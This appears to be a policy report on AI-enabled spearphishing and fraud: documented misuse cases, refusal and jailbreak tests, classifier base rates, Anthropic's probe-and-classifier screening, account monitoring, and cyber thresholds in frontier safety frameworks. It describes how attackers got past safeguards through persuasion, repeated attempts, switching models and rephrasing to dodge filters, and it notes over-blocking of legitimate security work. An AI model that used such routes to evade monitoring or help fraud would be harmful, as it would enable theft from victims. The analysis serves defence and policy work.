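The Russian case comes closest to a complete AI-run spearphishing campaign. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its human operators stepped in mainly to refine the automated workflows. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. A state service could have run such a campaign without AI, so AI probably saved time and labour. Anthropic notes that none of the hacking operations in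 its report depended on a wholly new technique.

Other hacking groups used models for narrower tasks. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes a China-linked group from Google's September report that used models to profile targets and to draft and translate messages. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, a group Google calls UNC6148 used the company's Gemini models to find email addresses and account details before phishing people in Ukraine and the defence sector. Google disabled the group's assets.

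The dating-app studio worked on a much larger scale. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to people who believed the apps' claim that everyone on them was human. If each message took a person one minute, the same work would occupy nearly 500 full-time staff for those two weeks. The studio still recruited gig workers for the video calls and social media contact that made the apps seem genuine. Users paid for messages with in-app coins, so this was high-volume fraud rather than spearphishing in the strict sense. But it showed that a model can keep up a deception over many messages, which the email experiments did not test.

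The Cambodian network used ChatGPT for office work as well as for deceiving victims in investment, romance and gambling scams. Its members had the model draft internal notices and translate conversations between staff. The Russian influence operation in OpenAI's October report used the company's models mainly to write reports to a superior. Such work helps a criminal organisation run, but a single request to translate a staff notice looks much like one from a legitimate business.

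Google's account of the general trend became more alarming over the year. In February, it reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, social engineering and developing malware. By May, it saw a shift to "industrial-scale" use, and in November it reported that attackers were increasingly deploying groups of autonomous agents. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), one criminal used such a system to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, though that count does not measure the victims' losses.

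### Losses, and what the companies cannot see

Official statistics record losses but do not isolate AI's share. In 2024, the FBI recorded a little over $70 million in losses from phishing and spoofing, or about $360 per complaint. It counts business email compromise separately, and that year it recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from 21,442 complaints, or roughly $129,000 each. Much of the damage that starts with a deceptive message therefore appears outside the phishing category. If better models raised losses from business email compromise by only 5%, the extra harm would be about $140 million a year, twice the total for phishing and spoofing. There is no good evidence on whether the effect is nearer 0% or 50%.

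The companies' reports cannot settle this, because each covers only the misuse that one company detected on its own service. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical. It has also analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations and banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to write malware. This does not show that attackers use models mostly for malware, because the set contains only accounts that broke Anthropic's cyber rules and might not include a fraudster who only wrote romantic messages. Malware may also be easier to recognise than a deceptive email.

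A company also loses sight of an operation that leaves its platform. OpenAI learned from the scammers' chats that some of the Cambodian network's victims had lost thousands of dollars, and it began its investigation after a tip from WhatsApp. When attackers run a model on their own machines, no AI company sees how they use it.

Even complete records would not show what the same attacker would have done without AI. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, so its investigators have to judge what the operation would otherwise have needed. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish such reports. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the November report, also promoted a Google security product. The reports are good evidence that attackers use models for phishing and fraud,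 and of which tasks they use them for, but poor evidence of how common this is or how much harm it adds.

### Whether writing was ever the bottleneck

Some people doubt the second premise because they think writing never held attackers back. Criminals made money from clumsy emails for decades before language models existed. A fraudster can copy a template, and the German researcher needed only seven minutes to write a good personal email. In their view, the hard parts are getting past technical defences, turning a click into access and moving the money, so a model that writes better emails adds little. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that tests of what models can do are a poor measure of the danger they pose.

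That paper cites *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), in which the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that some scammers tell an implausible story on purpose. Replying takes time, and most people who answer a first message never pay. An absurd story puts off sceptics early and leaves the scammer with the most gullible. If Herley is right, these scammers do not want a more convincing first email.

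A small extension of the cost model makes the point precisely. Let r be the share of targets who reply, k the cost of the conversation with each of them, and q the share of repliers who eventually pay. The scam is profitable when

r × q × v > c + r × k

If the first message is free, c is zero and the condition becomes q × v > k. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of repliers pay $1,000, so each reply is worth $10 on average. If the conversation takes half an hour of work at $30 an hour, it costs $15, and the scammer loses an average of $5 per reply, however cheap or well written the first email was.

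This is a strong argument against worrying about models that only write opening messages, but a weaker one against worrying about models that also handle the conversation. If a model does that for 50 cents, the same reply earns $9.50, and the scammer no longer has much reason to deter sceptics. The dating-app case suggests that models can already do this work in bulk, at least where the users are looking for company.

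The objection is also wrong about some targets. Seven minutes is trivial for an attacker pursuing a finance director, and a generic email to everyone else takes no effort to write. But at seven minutes each, writing personally to 10,000 people of moderate value would take nearly 1,200 hours, so research and writing really were the bottleneck for those targets.

Models have also taken over some of the technical work that the objection treats as the hard part. In the Russian case they set up the infrastructure, sent the emails and helped to extract the stolen data. Anthropic's investigators found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to target and how to profit from the results. Receiving and hiding stolen money may therefore remain a limit. If a gang can safely handle only 50 payments a month, finding 100 victims willing to pay helps it only by letting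 it choose the 50 richest. If that raised the average payment from $1,000 to $1,500, losses would grow by half with the same number of victims.

### What restricting one model achieves

A restriction prevents only the harm that attackers would have done with the model beyond what they do without it. To continue the invented example, suppose the restricted model would get 150 clicks per 1,000 targets, while small open-weight models get 100 and generic emails get 39. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses 50 clicks, and one who goes back to generic email loses 111. If four in five attackers switch to an open-weight model and the rest go back to generic email, the average loss is about 62 clicks, a little over half of the 111 that the restricted model would have added to generic email. If open-weight models catch up with the restricted model, those who switch lose nothing, and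 the average loss falls to about 22.

Attackers already have good substitutes for a new model when writing personalised emails, as the German experiment with small models showed. Larger open-weight models can presumably do better. Restricting a new closed model because it writes such emails well would probably prevent little harm now, since attackers do not need it.

How much a new model adds is less certain for longer and more technical work, such as running a whole campaign or maintaining many conversations, where the gap between models may be wider. The 2026 dispute over whether weaker models could match Anthropic's Fable 5 was about such a gap. Some attackers evidently value access to the best models. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access credentials and one criminal group that tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways. This does not prove that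 open-weight models are much worse, because stolen access is also convenient and somebody else pays for the computing.

Attackers do switch models when a safeguard hinders them. Staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu, who were trying to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models, gave up on Anthropic's Fable because its safeguards spoiled the results. They moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. In a case involving biological research, a developer built a platform to give scientists covert access to Claude and to send a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Mali's state intelligence service runs a surveillance system on local models, and the system kept working after Anthropic banned the person who had built it with Claude.

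Switching models can still leave an attacker worse off. Anthropic believes that its safeguards pushed one researcher working on dangerous influenza viruses towards weaker models that gave much less help. The same would be true of spearphishing if weaker models were clearly worse at it. The evidence suggests that they are only slightly worse at writing single emails, and nobody has measured the difference for complete campaigns.

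Restriction may also be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers' access to an equally good model. Suppose that releasing a model would cause $5 million a month in losses beyond what its best substitute allows, and that an equally good open-weight model appears eight months later. Perfect restriction would prevent $40 million in losses if the gap between the model and its substitutes stays constant until then, or $20 million if the gap shrinks steadily to zero. The developer would have to weigh that against eight months of lost legitimate use.

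The benefit of delaying a model's release ends when attackers get a substitute, unless defenders have used the time to prepare. A few months may be enough to write and distribute a fix for a software flaw, and the fix keeps working after attackers get the tool. Spearphishing has no equivalent fix, because the attacker exploits trust between people. Organisations could still use the time to install filters based on language models or to require a second check on payments, and those measures would continue to prevent losses after the delay.

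A closed release can itself shorten the delay, because other developers can train their own models on the released model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes open-weight models, and believes the company used them to train Qwen. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about cybersecurity, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. It has seen no such attempts against its Mythos 5 model, which is not open to the general public. A developer that wants the longest delay may therefore have to limit access to the whole model, because refusing phishing requests does not stop others from copying its general ability.

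## Telling harmful use from legitimate use, and where a restriction can be placed

The third premise is that some restriction can separate harmful from legitimate use. This is mostly false for single messages, because a fraudster and an honest business can use the same words. It is more plausible when a request involves harmful software, or when a company can look at everything an account has done. Someone could step in at several points between a user's request and a victim's loss, and the evidence of intent tends to be better at later points.

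### The argument from context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main objection to restricting the model itself in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. A phishing email might tell someone that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment, which a colleague might also do. The harm is in the attachment or the linked page, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. They conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all, which would also prevent uses such as marketing.

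That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person agreed. They still think it reasonable for developers to refuse all nude images, because this burdens legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would. A developer can therefore refuse a whole category of requests without knowing anyone's intent, provided few people have a good reason to make them. Emails are far too broad a category, but there are narrower ones, such as payment demands in the name of a tax authority.

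*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in training models to refuse but think the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

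### Four kinds of message

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that Meta's chatbot wrote an email offering older people free coffee at a charity event. A real café could have sent the same email, which fits the argument that a model needs context to tell harmful use from legitimate use. But the request had stated that the aim was to scam people, so the model had the context and wrote the email anyway. The argument explains why a criminal who hides the aim can get such an email, but not why one who states it can.

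A phishing exercise for training staff has to resemble a real attack, or it would teach employees little. Only the employer's permission makes it legitimate. Such exercises are common. The security firm Proofpoint studied millions of test emails that its clients sent to their own staff in 2024. A model that refused to write any deceptive email would be useless for these exercises.

In an authorised security test, the testers may use a captured password to enter the client's network. Every step can match a criminal's, but the testers are working under a contract that the model cannot verify. Anthropic similarly says that legitimate and harmful cases of this kind of work differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation.

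If a user asks for a payload as well as the message that carries it, the request contains the evidence of harmful use that Narayanan and Kapoor say the model usually lacks. Some security testers also need working payloads, but far fewer people have a good reason to ask for one than for a persuasive email, so refusing turns away fewer legitimate users.

### Payload, impersonation and scale as signs of intent

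A payload is the clearest of the three signs of harmful use, but business email compromise often has none. In other cases, the harmful page already exists and the model writes only the message.

Impersonation is not a reliable sign of harmful use, because assistants write in their managers' names and agencies write in the names of banks. Spearphishing also does not always involve impersonating a real person. In the German university experiment, the senders were invented. A request to write as an institution is a better sign if hardly anyone outside that institution has reason to write for it. A developer could have its model refuse to write tax demands or bank security alerts, and this would inconvenience only a few trainers, researchers and novelists.

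The number of recipients can be a misleading sign of whether an email campaign is harmful. A shop's newsletter goes to more people than most frauds do, while an attack on a finance director may be a single email. Researching hundreds of strangers and writing to each of them individually is less common, but recruiters, salespeople and fundraisers all do it.

### Refusal training

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. A model can assess a request only from what is in the conversation, so this training works best against people who reveal a criminal purpose.

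In 2025, Reuters reporters asked six chatbots to write emails to defraud older people (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Grok wrote a phishing email when asked. ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly refused when the intent to defraud was clear, but complied after mild persuasion or a simple excuse. Answers also varied between sessions. Grok refused one request, then complied with it a few minutes later in a new chat. After Reuters told Google what Gemini had written, the company said it had retrained the chatbot.

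Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard who worked with the reporters, ran a more systematic test with Simon Lermen. They sent each of six models ten requests of each of four kinds and had another model judge the 240 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least seven of the ten requests of at least one kind. Samples this small give imprecise rates, and the 95% confidence interval for seven out of ten runs from about 40% to 89%.

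Some of the requests contained no sign of fraud, such as one for a message in which a grandchild in trouble asks a grandparent for money. Heiding and Lermen counted a model as failing if it wrote this message, although a real grandchild might need one like it. Other requests were truthfully described as being for research. The test had no comparison set of legitimate requests, so it measured how often models help a fraudster but not how often a stricter model would refuse an honest user.

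The researchers then sent some of the AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked a link. Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", but the links led only to a page explaining the study. Most volunteers received more than one email, and the click rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268). That is slightly below the 5.8% Proofpoint found for its clients' test emails, even though the reporters had picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen.

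Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports newer, more general tests of Fable 5.1, released in September, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful single requests through the developer interface. The figure was 99.53% on the Claude website, where the model also gets standing safety instructions. It wrongly refused 0% of harmless requests through the developer interface and 0.34% on the website. When working as a coding agent, it refused 90.3% of malicious requests. Anthropic does not give a separate figure for phishing, but it found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent Claude model. This matters for phishing because authorisation is often the only difference between a legitimate test and a crime.

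Even a high refusal rate may not stop someone who tries repeatedly. If a model refused 90% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real failures probably cluster around certain requests, so this is only a rough guide. More generally, the US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) showed that users can bypass safeguards on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

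Stricter training also makes it harder for a company to compete. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier can check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. The developer can adjust it without retraining the model but, like the model, it may lack the context needed to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. It also has to find a few harmful requests among a very large number of harmless ones.

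Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

There are about 100 false alarms for every true one. In general, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

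(1 − s) × f / (s × d)

where s is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. Better detection hardly helps, since even catching every harmful request leaves the ratio at 100. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% brings it down to ten.

Whether 100 false alarms for each harmful request stopped are too many depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much a missed request does. If each false alarm wastes 50 cents' worth of an honest user's time, stopping one harmful request costs users about $50. At the German experiment's rate of 61 extra clicks per 1,000 personalised emails, and if one click in a hundred leads to a $1,000 payment, a single email adds about 61 cents of expected harm. Blocking requests one email at a time would therefore do far more harm than good. A request for ransomware could lead to losses of many thousands of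 dollars, which would justify the same number of false alarms. The costs and the payment rate are invented, but the gap is wide enough to suggest why a developer might accept many false alarms for malware and few for email. A request for a program that writes and sends thousands of emails is closer to the ransomware case.

### How Fable 5's classifiers treat phishing

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 as a general-purpose model with unusually strong cyber safeguards. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a two-stage screening system. Fable 5.1 uses the same design, and according to its system card, a probe first monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block.

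Screening in two stages eases the base-rate problem. If the probe in the invented example forwarded one request in 100 without missing any harmful ones, the share of harmful requests would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100 among those forwarded. A second classifier with the same error rates would then raise only one false alarm per true alarm.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories and lists some related topics that these classifiers do not cover.

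| Category | Examples close to phishing | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use: helps attackers far more than defenders | Phishing to deliver malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use: authorisation makes the difference | Red teaming, penetration testing, credential theft | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use: more often defensive | Identifying people from public sources | Allow many requests, block a large share |
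| Benign use | Security awareness training | Allow, apart from false alarms |
| Outside these classifiers | Fraud and social engineering without malware or other cyber context | Other classifiers block some of these topics |

Besides blocking requests, Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, so it can allow a request and still act on the account later. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request usually goes to the less capable Opus 4.8.

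The cyber classifiers therefore cover only part of phishing. They should block an email that delivers malware, and probably a fake login page, which would count as credential theft. They don't cover a fraudulent message that only asks an accounts clerk to pay a new supplier, though Anthropic's usage policy still forbids it, and the model's training or another classifier may stop it. An authorised phishing test could count as red teaming, which the classifiers block, or as awareness training, which they allow. Legitimate testers may thus meet more obstacles than a fraudster whose messages contain nothing technical.

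OpenAI's rule is broader and lists social engineering among the forms of "Cyber Abuse" it forbids. But Anthropic's general rules also forbid phishing, and a company's rules for customers do not show what its filters detect.

Many of Fable 5's false alarms come from a deliberate safety margin, a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the developer blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger than for any earlier model. In the invented example, a wider margin might increase detection from 99% to 99.9% and false alarms from 1% to 5%. The classifier would then miss a tenth as many harmful requests but raise about 500 false alarms for each true one.

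At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident-response and forensic work to Opus 4.8. Both accounts can be true if security work makes up only a small share of sessions, because the average would then hide how often the safeguards trigger for security workers. A classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June flagged more harmless coding requests. By September the company had reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1, although its safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5.

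If flagged requests go to a weaker model, users flagged by mistake still get an answer. This prevents harm only if the weaker model can't do the task or refuses it. The approach suits finding difficult software flaws, where Fable 5 has a clear lead, but it would do little against persuasive emails, which models from 2024 already wrote well.

### Account monitoring

An account's history can reveal a purpose that no single request does. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes the users of a small group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, who wrote emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. Research firms routinely send similar invitations, but these users had also asked for information about people in the United States, the locations of federal buildings, and guidance on face-swapping software.

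Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring a much easier technical problem than building safety into a model. A human analyst can review hundreds of requests at length and use a real attack as evidence of the account's purpose. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated exchanges. TechRadar's *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance* reports that some Chinese users phrased requests about surveillance tools to avoid triggering filters, but OpenAI still found and banned their accounts. It also banned North Korean accounts that had been exploring phishing and password theft.

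The base-rate arithmetic shows why more evidence helps so much. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a user is harmful by d / f, which is 99 in the example. Suppose that one account in 10,000 is harmful:

| Independent alarms | Chance that the account is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 99% |

In practice, alarms are not independent. A company that runs phishing exercises would set off the same alarm every day, and the repeats would add no evidence of harmful use. Different kinds of alarms, such as one for research on officials and another for interest in face-swapping, are more informative together.

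Monitoring usually detects misuse too late to protect the first victims, and a banned user may open another account or switch to another company's model. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, because the company has to keep what they write. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from customers whose data it had agreed not to keep. According to Forrester, Anthropic does not train on this data and logs any access by staff.

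Wrongly restricting an account does more damage than wrongly blocking a request, since the user may lose the model for all their work. OpenAI limited access to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex for accounts whose activity looked suspicious, and users could regain it by verifying themselves. The company said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases, because verification might not suit everyone. Checking requests spares honest users from account-wide restrictions but gives up some of the evidence that makes account monitoring effective.

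OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a combination of refusal training, systems that block or redirect suspicious requests, and action against accounts after automated and human review. OpenAI also acknowledges that no system can guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

### Identity checks

Checking who a user is can help show that a security test is authorised. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for photo identification and organisations for their registration details. In-house teams that want to run penetration tests must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic still bars any request with stated malicious intent.

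These checks deter people who would be easy to trace, and they let a developer keep strict rules for unverified users. They don't show what a verified person will do with a particular message, and an attacker may hijack a verified account. Anthropic and OpenAI try to prevent hijacking by requiring stronger login security. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* requires individual users to have a paid plan and a hardware security key.

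The burden falls most heavily on small firms and independent researchers. Individuals cannot apply for Anthropic's penetration-testing tier, and organisations may wait more than two weeks for a decision. That may be acceptable for professional penetration testers, but a developer could hardly make everyone who wants help with an email apply and wait.

### Defences on the recipient's side

The recipient's organisation has evidence the model's developer doesn't have, including the sender's address, the link and the payment request. The organisation's defences also work against messages written by people and by open-weight models that no company monitors.

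| Defence | What it checks | What it can stop | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filtering | Text, links, attachments and sender | Bulk campaigns and known harmful links | New messages with nothing obviously wrong | Lost or delayed mail |
| Sender authentication | Whether mail comes from the domain it names | Forged addresses | Hijacked accounts and invented senders with their own domains | Set-up work |
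| Phishing-resistant login | Whether the login page belongs to the real site | Password theft through fake pages | Fraudulent payments and harmful attachments | Extra devices and account recovery |
| Payment checks | Whether the request and the payee are genuine | Transfers after a successful deception | Theft of information | Delay |

Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses the best defences against phishing. Scanners do stop a lot of it. BMO, a North American bank, told Reuters that it blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees each month. Email filters also have a more favourable base rate than model developers, because phishing makes up a larger share of incoming mail than of chatbot requests.

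But the filter at the German university caught almost none of the personalised emails, and Heiding and Lermen explain that this may get worse because many filters look for patterns from known attacks, while a model can write every email differently. Attackers can also test their messages on the same models that defenders use.

AI filters can do better, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the volunteer study, but their results depend heavily on how they are set up. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports 220,000 tests on AI agents that handle email, using 11 models and ten styles of standing instruction. With one model, the share of phishing emails that got through ranged from under 1% to 97% depending on the configuration, so an organisation cannot judge its protection by which model it has bought.

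Heiding and Lermen favour cryptographic sender authentication, which lets recipients confirm who sent a message without judging its text. They also propose identity checks for people who buy domain names, which would make it harder to set up a convincing false business but would somewhat reduce honest buyers' privacy.

Phishing-resistant login protects people even after they have believed a phishing message. A hardware key or passkey works only on the site where its owner registered it, so an attacker can't use a copy of the login page to capture a working login. This also makes a stolen password much less useful.

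Payment checks come last, and they address fraud that involves no malware or password. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on a link in the 2025 experiment, had earlier given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. When an email announces new bank details for a supplier, a business can call the supplier on a number it already has. Making 100 ten-minute calls a year costs $500 if labor is $30 an hour. The average reported loss from business email compromise is about $129,000, so the calls pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of such a loss by 0.4 percentage points.

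Most of the people who pay for these defences don't profit from the models. A bank can spread the cost over its customers, but a retired person has no security department and relies on a mail provider and a bank for protection. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs that misuse imposes on society, but see no legal way to make them do so.

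## Capability thresholds for cyber-offence and where social engineering falls

Strict classifiers and identity checks burden honest users, so AI companies reserve their strongest safeguards for the models they consider most dangerous. Many companies identify those models using a frontier safety framework, a published policy on severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company says it will add safeguards, limit release or stop development.

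Most thresholds for cyber-offence concern finding flaws in software or running a whole intrusion, so a model that is very good at deceiving people can stay below nearly all of them.

### How a threshold is built

A complete threshold has five parts: a threat scenario, the actor who would carry it out, the model capability that would help them, a baseline of what they could do without the model, and the response the company promises. The threshold for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all five. The phishing column in this table is an invented example for comparison.

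| Part | OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons | A possible threshold for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | An attack with a known biological or chemical agent | Theft from thousands of small firms through tailored emails |
| Actor | A novice with basic technical training | A fraudster who can't program or write the victims' language |
| Capability | Gives "meaningful" help in creating the weapon | Researches targets, writes, replies and delivers a working payload |
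| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | Small open-weight models from 2024 |
| Response | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security against theft of the model | Identity checks for accounts that send messages in bulk |

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares four triggers that companies could use. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood or severity of harm, which is the most direct approach, but nobody can yet estimate either reliably. Outcome thresholds are based on how much the model would contribute to a specific disaster. Capability thresholds are the most common because they track risk better than computing power does and are easier to apply than risk thresholds.

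A company's capability thresholds depend on which harms it considers severe, and so does much of its testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes working backwards from the main ways a model could cause severe harm to the minimum abilities it would need. A company that wants to prevent a blackout will look for the ability to break into control systems and pay little attention to persuasion, whereas one that wants to prevent a wave of fraud will treat persuasion as one of the most important abilities to test.

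### One test case at six companies

A model that can run a spearphishing campaign using only known methods may reach one company's threshold but not another's, and the result can change between versions of the same company's framework. Such a model would choose targets in an organisation, write to each of them, answer their replies and deliver a working payload, such as a page that steals passwords. It would not find zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

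OpenAI has two sets of cyber thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, defines High and Critical levels. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document that explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, has three tiers. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI was still using the existing definition two weeks later, on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, was the company's first to meet the Critical cyber threshold.

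Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The same month, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The table gives the wording for Microsoft, Amazon and Google as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in January 2026.

| Company and level | What a model must do to reach it | Does the test model reach it? |
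|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of relevant software flaws | Arguably |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | No |
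| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Match public resources, or give material technical help with known methods of attack | Yes |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Give small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by the same means as High | Arguably |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | The same as Critical | No |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with "high impact" attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Probably not |
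| Meta (2025), Cyber 1 | Compromise a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | No |
| Meta (2025), Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them | No |
| Meta (2025), Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through "scaled long form fraud and scams" | Partly |
| Microsoft, Medium | Help a low-skilled person with simple phishing or social engineering by automating some of the planning but not the execution | It goes further |
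| Microsoft, High | Give a low- to medium-skilled person "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Probably not |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled person "meaningful uplift" in exploiting major flaws, or let experts carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | No |
| Amazon, Critical | Give a moderately skilled person "material uplift", beyond public tools, in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their use | No |
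| Anthropic (2025), version 2.2 | Significantly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Probably not |
| Anthropic (2026), version 3.4 | No cyber threshold | Nothing to reach |

OpenAI's High level is the hardest to judge. The word "including" in its definition suggests that the two routes it names are only examples. If so, the test model qualifies, because research and writing were a bottleneck for tailored email and the framework describes the associated risk as a great increase in the volume of existing attacks.

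A narrower reading of the threshold would exclude spearphishing, because stealing a password is only the start of an operation. To automate the whole attack, the model would also have to log in and reach the data or the money. Whether spearphishing meets the threshold also depends on the target. A fake login page that works against an office relying on passwords fails against one using hardware keys, and the threshold does not specify which office counts as "reasonably hardened".

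For OpenAI's leading models, the High rating itself may no longer matter. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached High, which requires strong safeguards against misuse before release. But OpenAI chooses those safeguards by listing the ways a particular severe harm could come about, so a High rating doesn't oblige the company to guard against phishing if phishing isn't on the list.

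OpenAI's examples for its newer tiers make it less clear where the test model falls. The Tier 1 examples include coordinated campaigns that affect several organisations, which describes a phishing campaign well. The Tier 2 examples combine an increase in the volume of existing attacks with technically novel ways of finding and exploiting flaws. The test model can increase the volume of attacks but cannot find or exploit flaws in new ways, so it reaches Tier 2 only if matching part of an example is enough.

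Microsoft is the only one of the six to name phishing in a cyber level, and the test model falls between its Medium and High levels. The model is beyond Medium because it carries out attacks instead of just helping to plan them. But emptying a company's payroll account is hardly "highly disruptive or destructive" in the way an attack on critical infrastructure, Microsoft's example for High, would be.

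Meta came closest to setting a threshold for fraud. Jackson and colleagues record that the scenario behind Cyber 3 was a scam automated from start to finish, which cost much less than the same service on the black market. The model would win the victim's trust, evade detection, coordinate across several platforms and move the money. The test model does much of this but doesn't move the money. It could still have reached the high or moderate level, because Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* set those levels by how much a model helped towards a scenario. Meta promised to stop developing a model at the critical level if it could not mitigate the risk.

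Under its 2026 framework, Meta still starts from outcomes and assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to one. The framework also keeps a separate group of possible outcomes that need more research before Meta can treat them as catastrophic. If large-scale scams now belong to that group, a model could no longer cross a threshold by enabling them.

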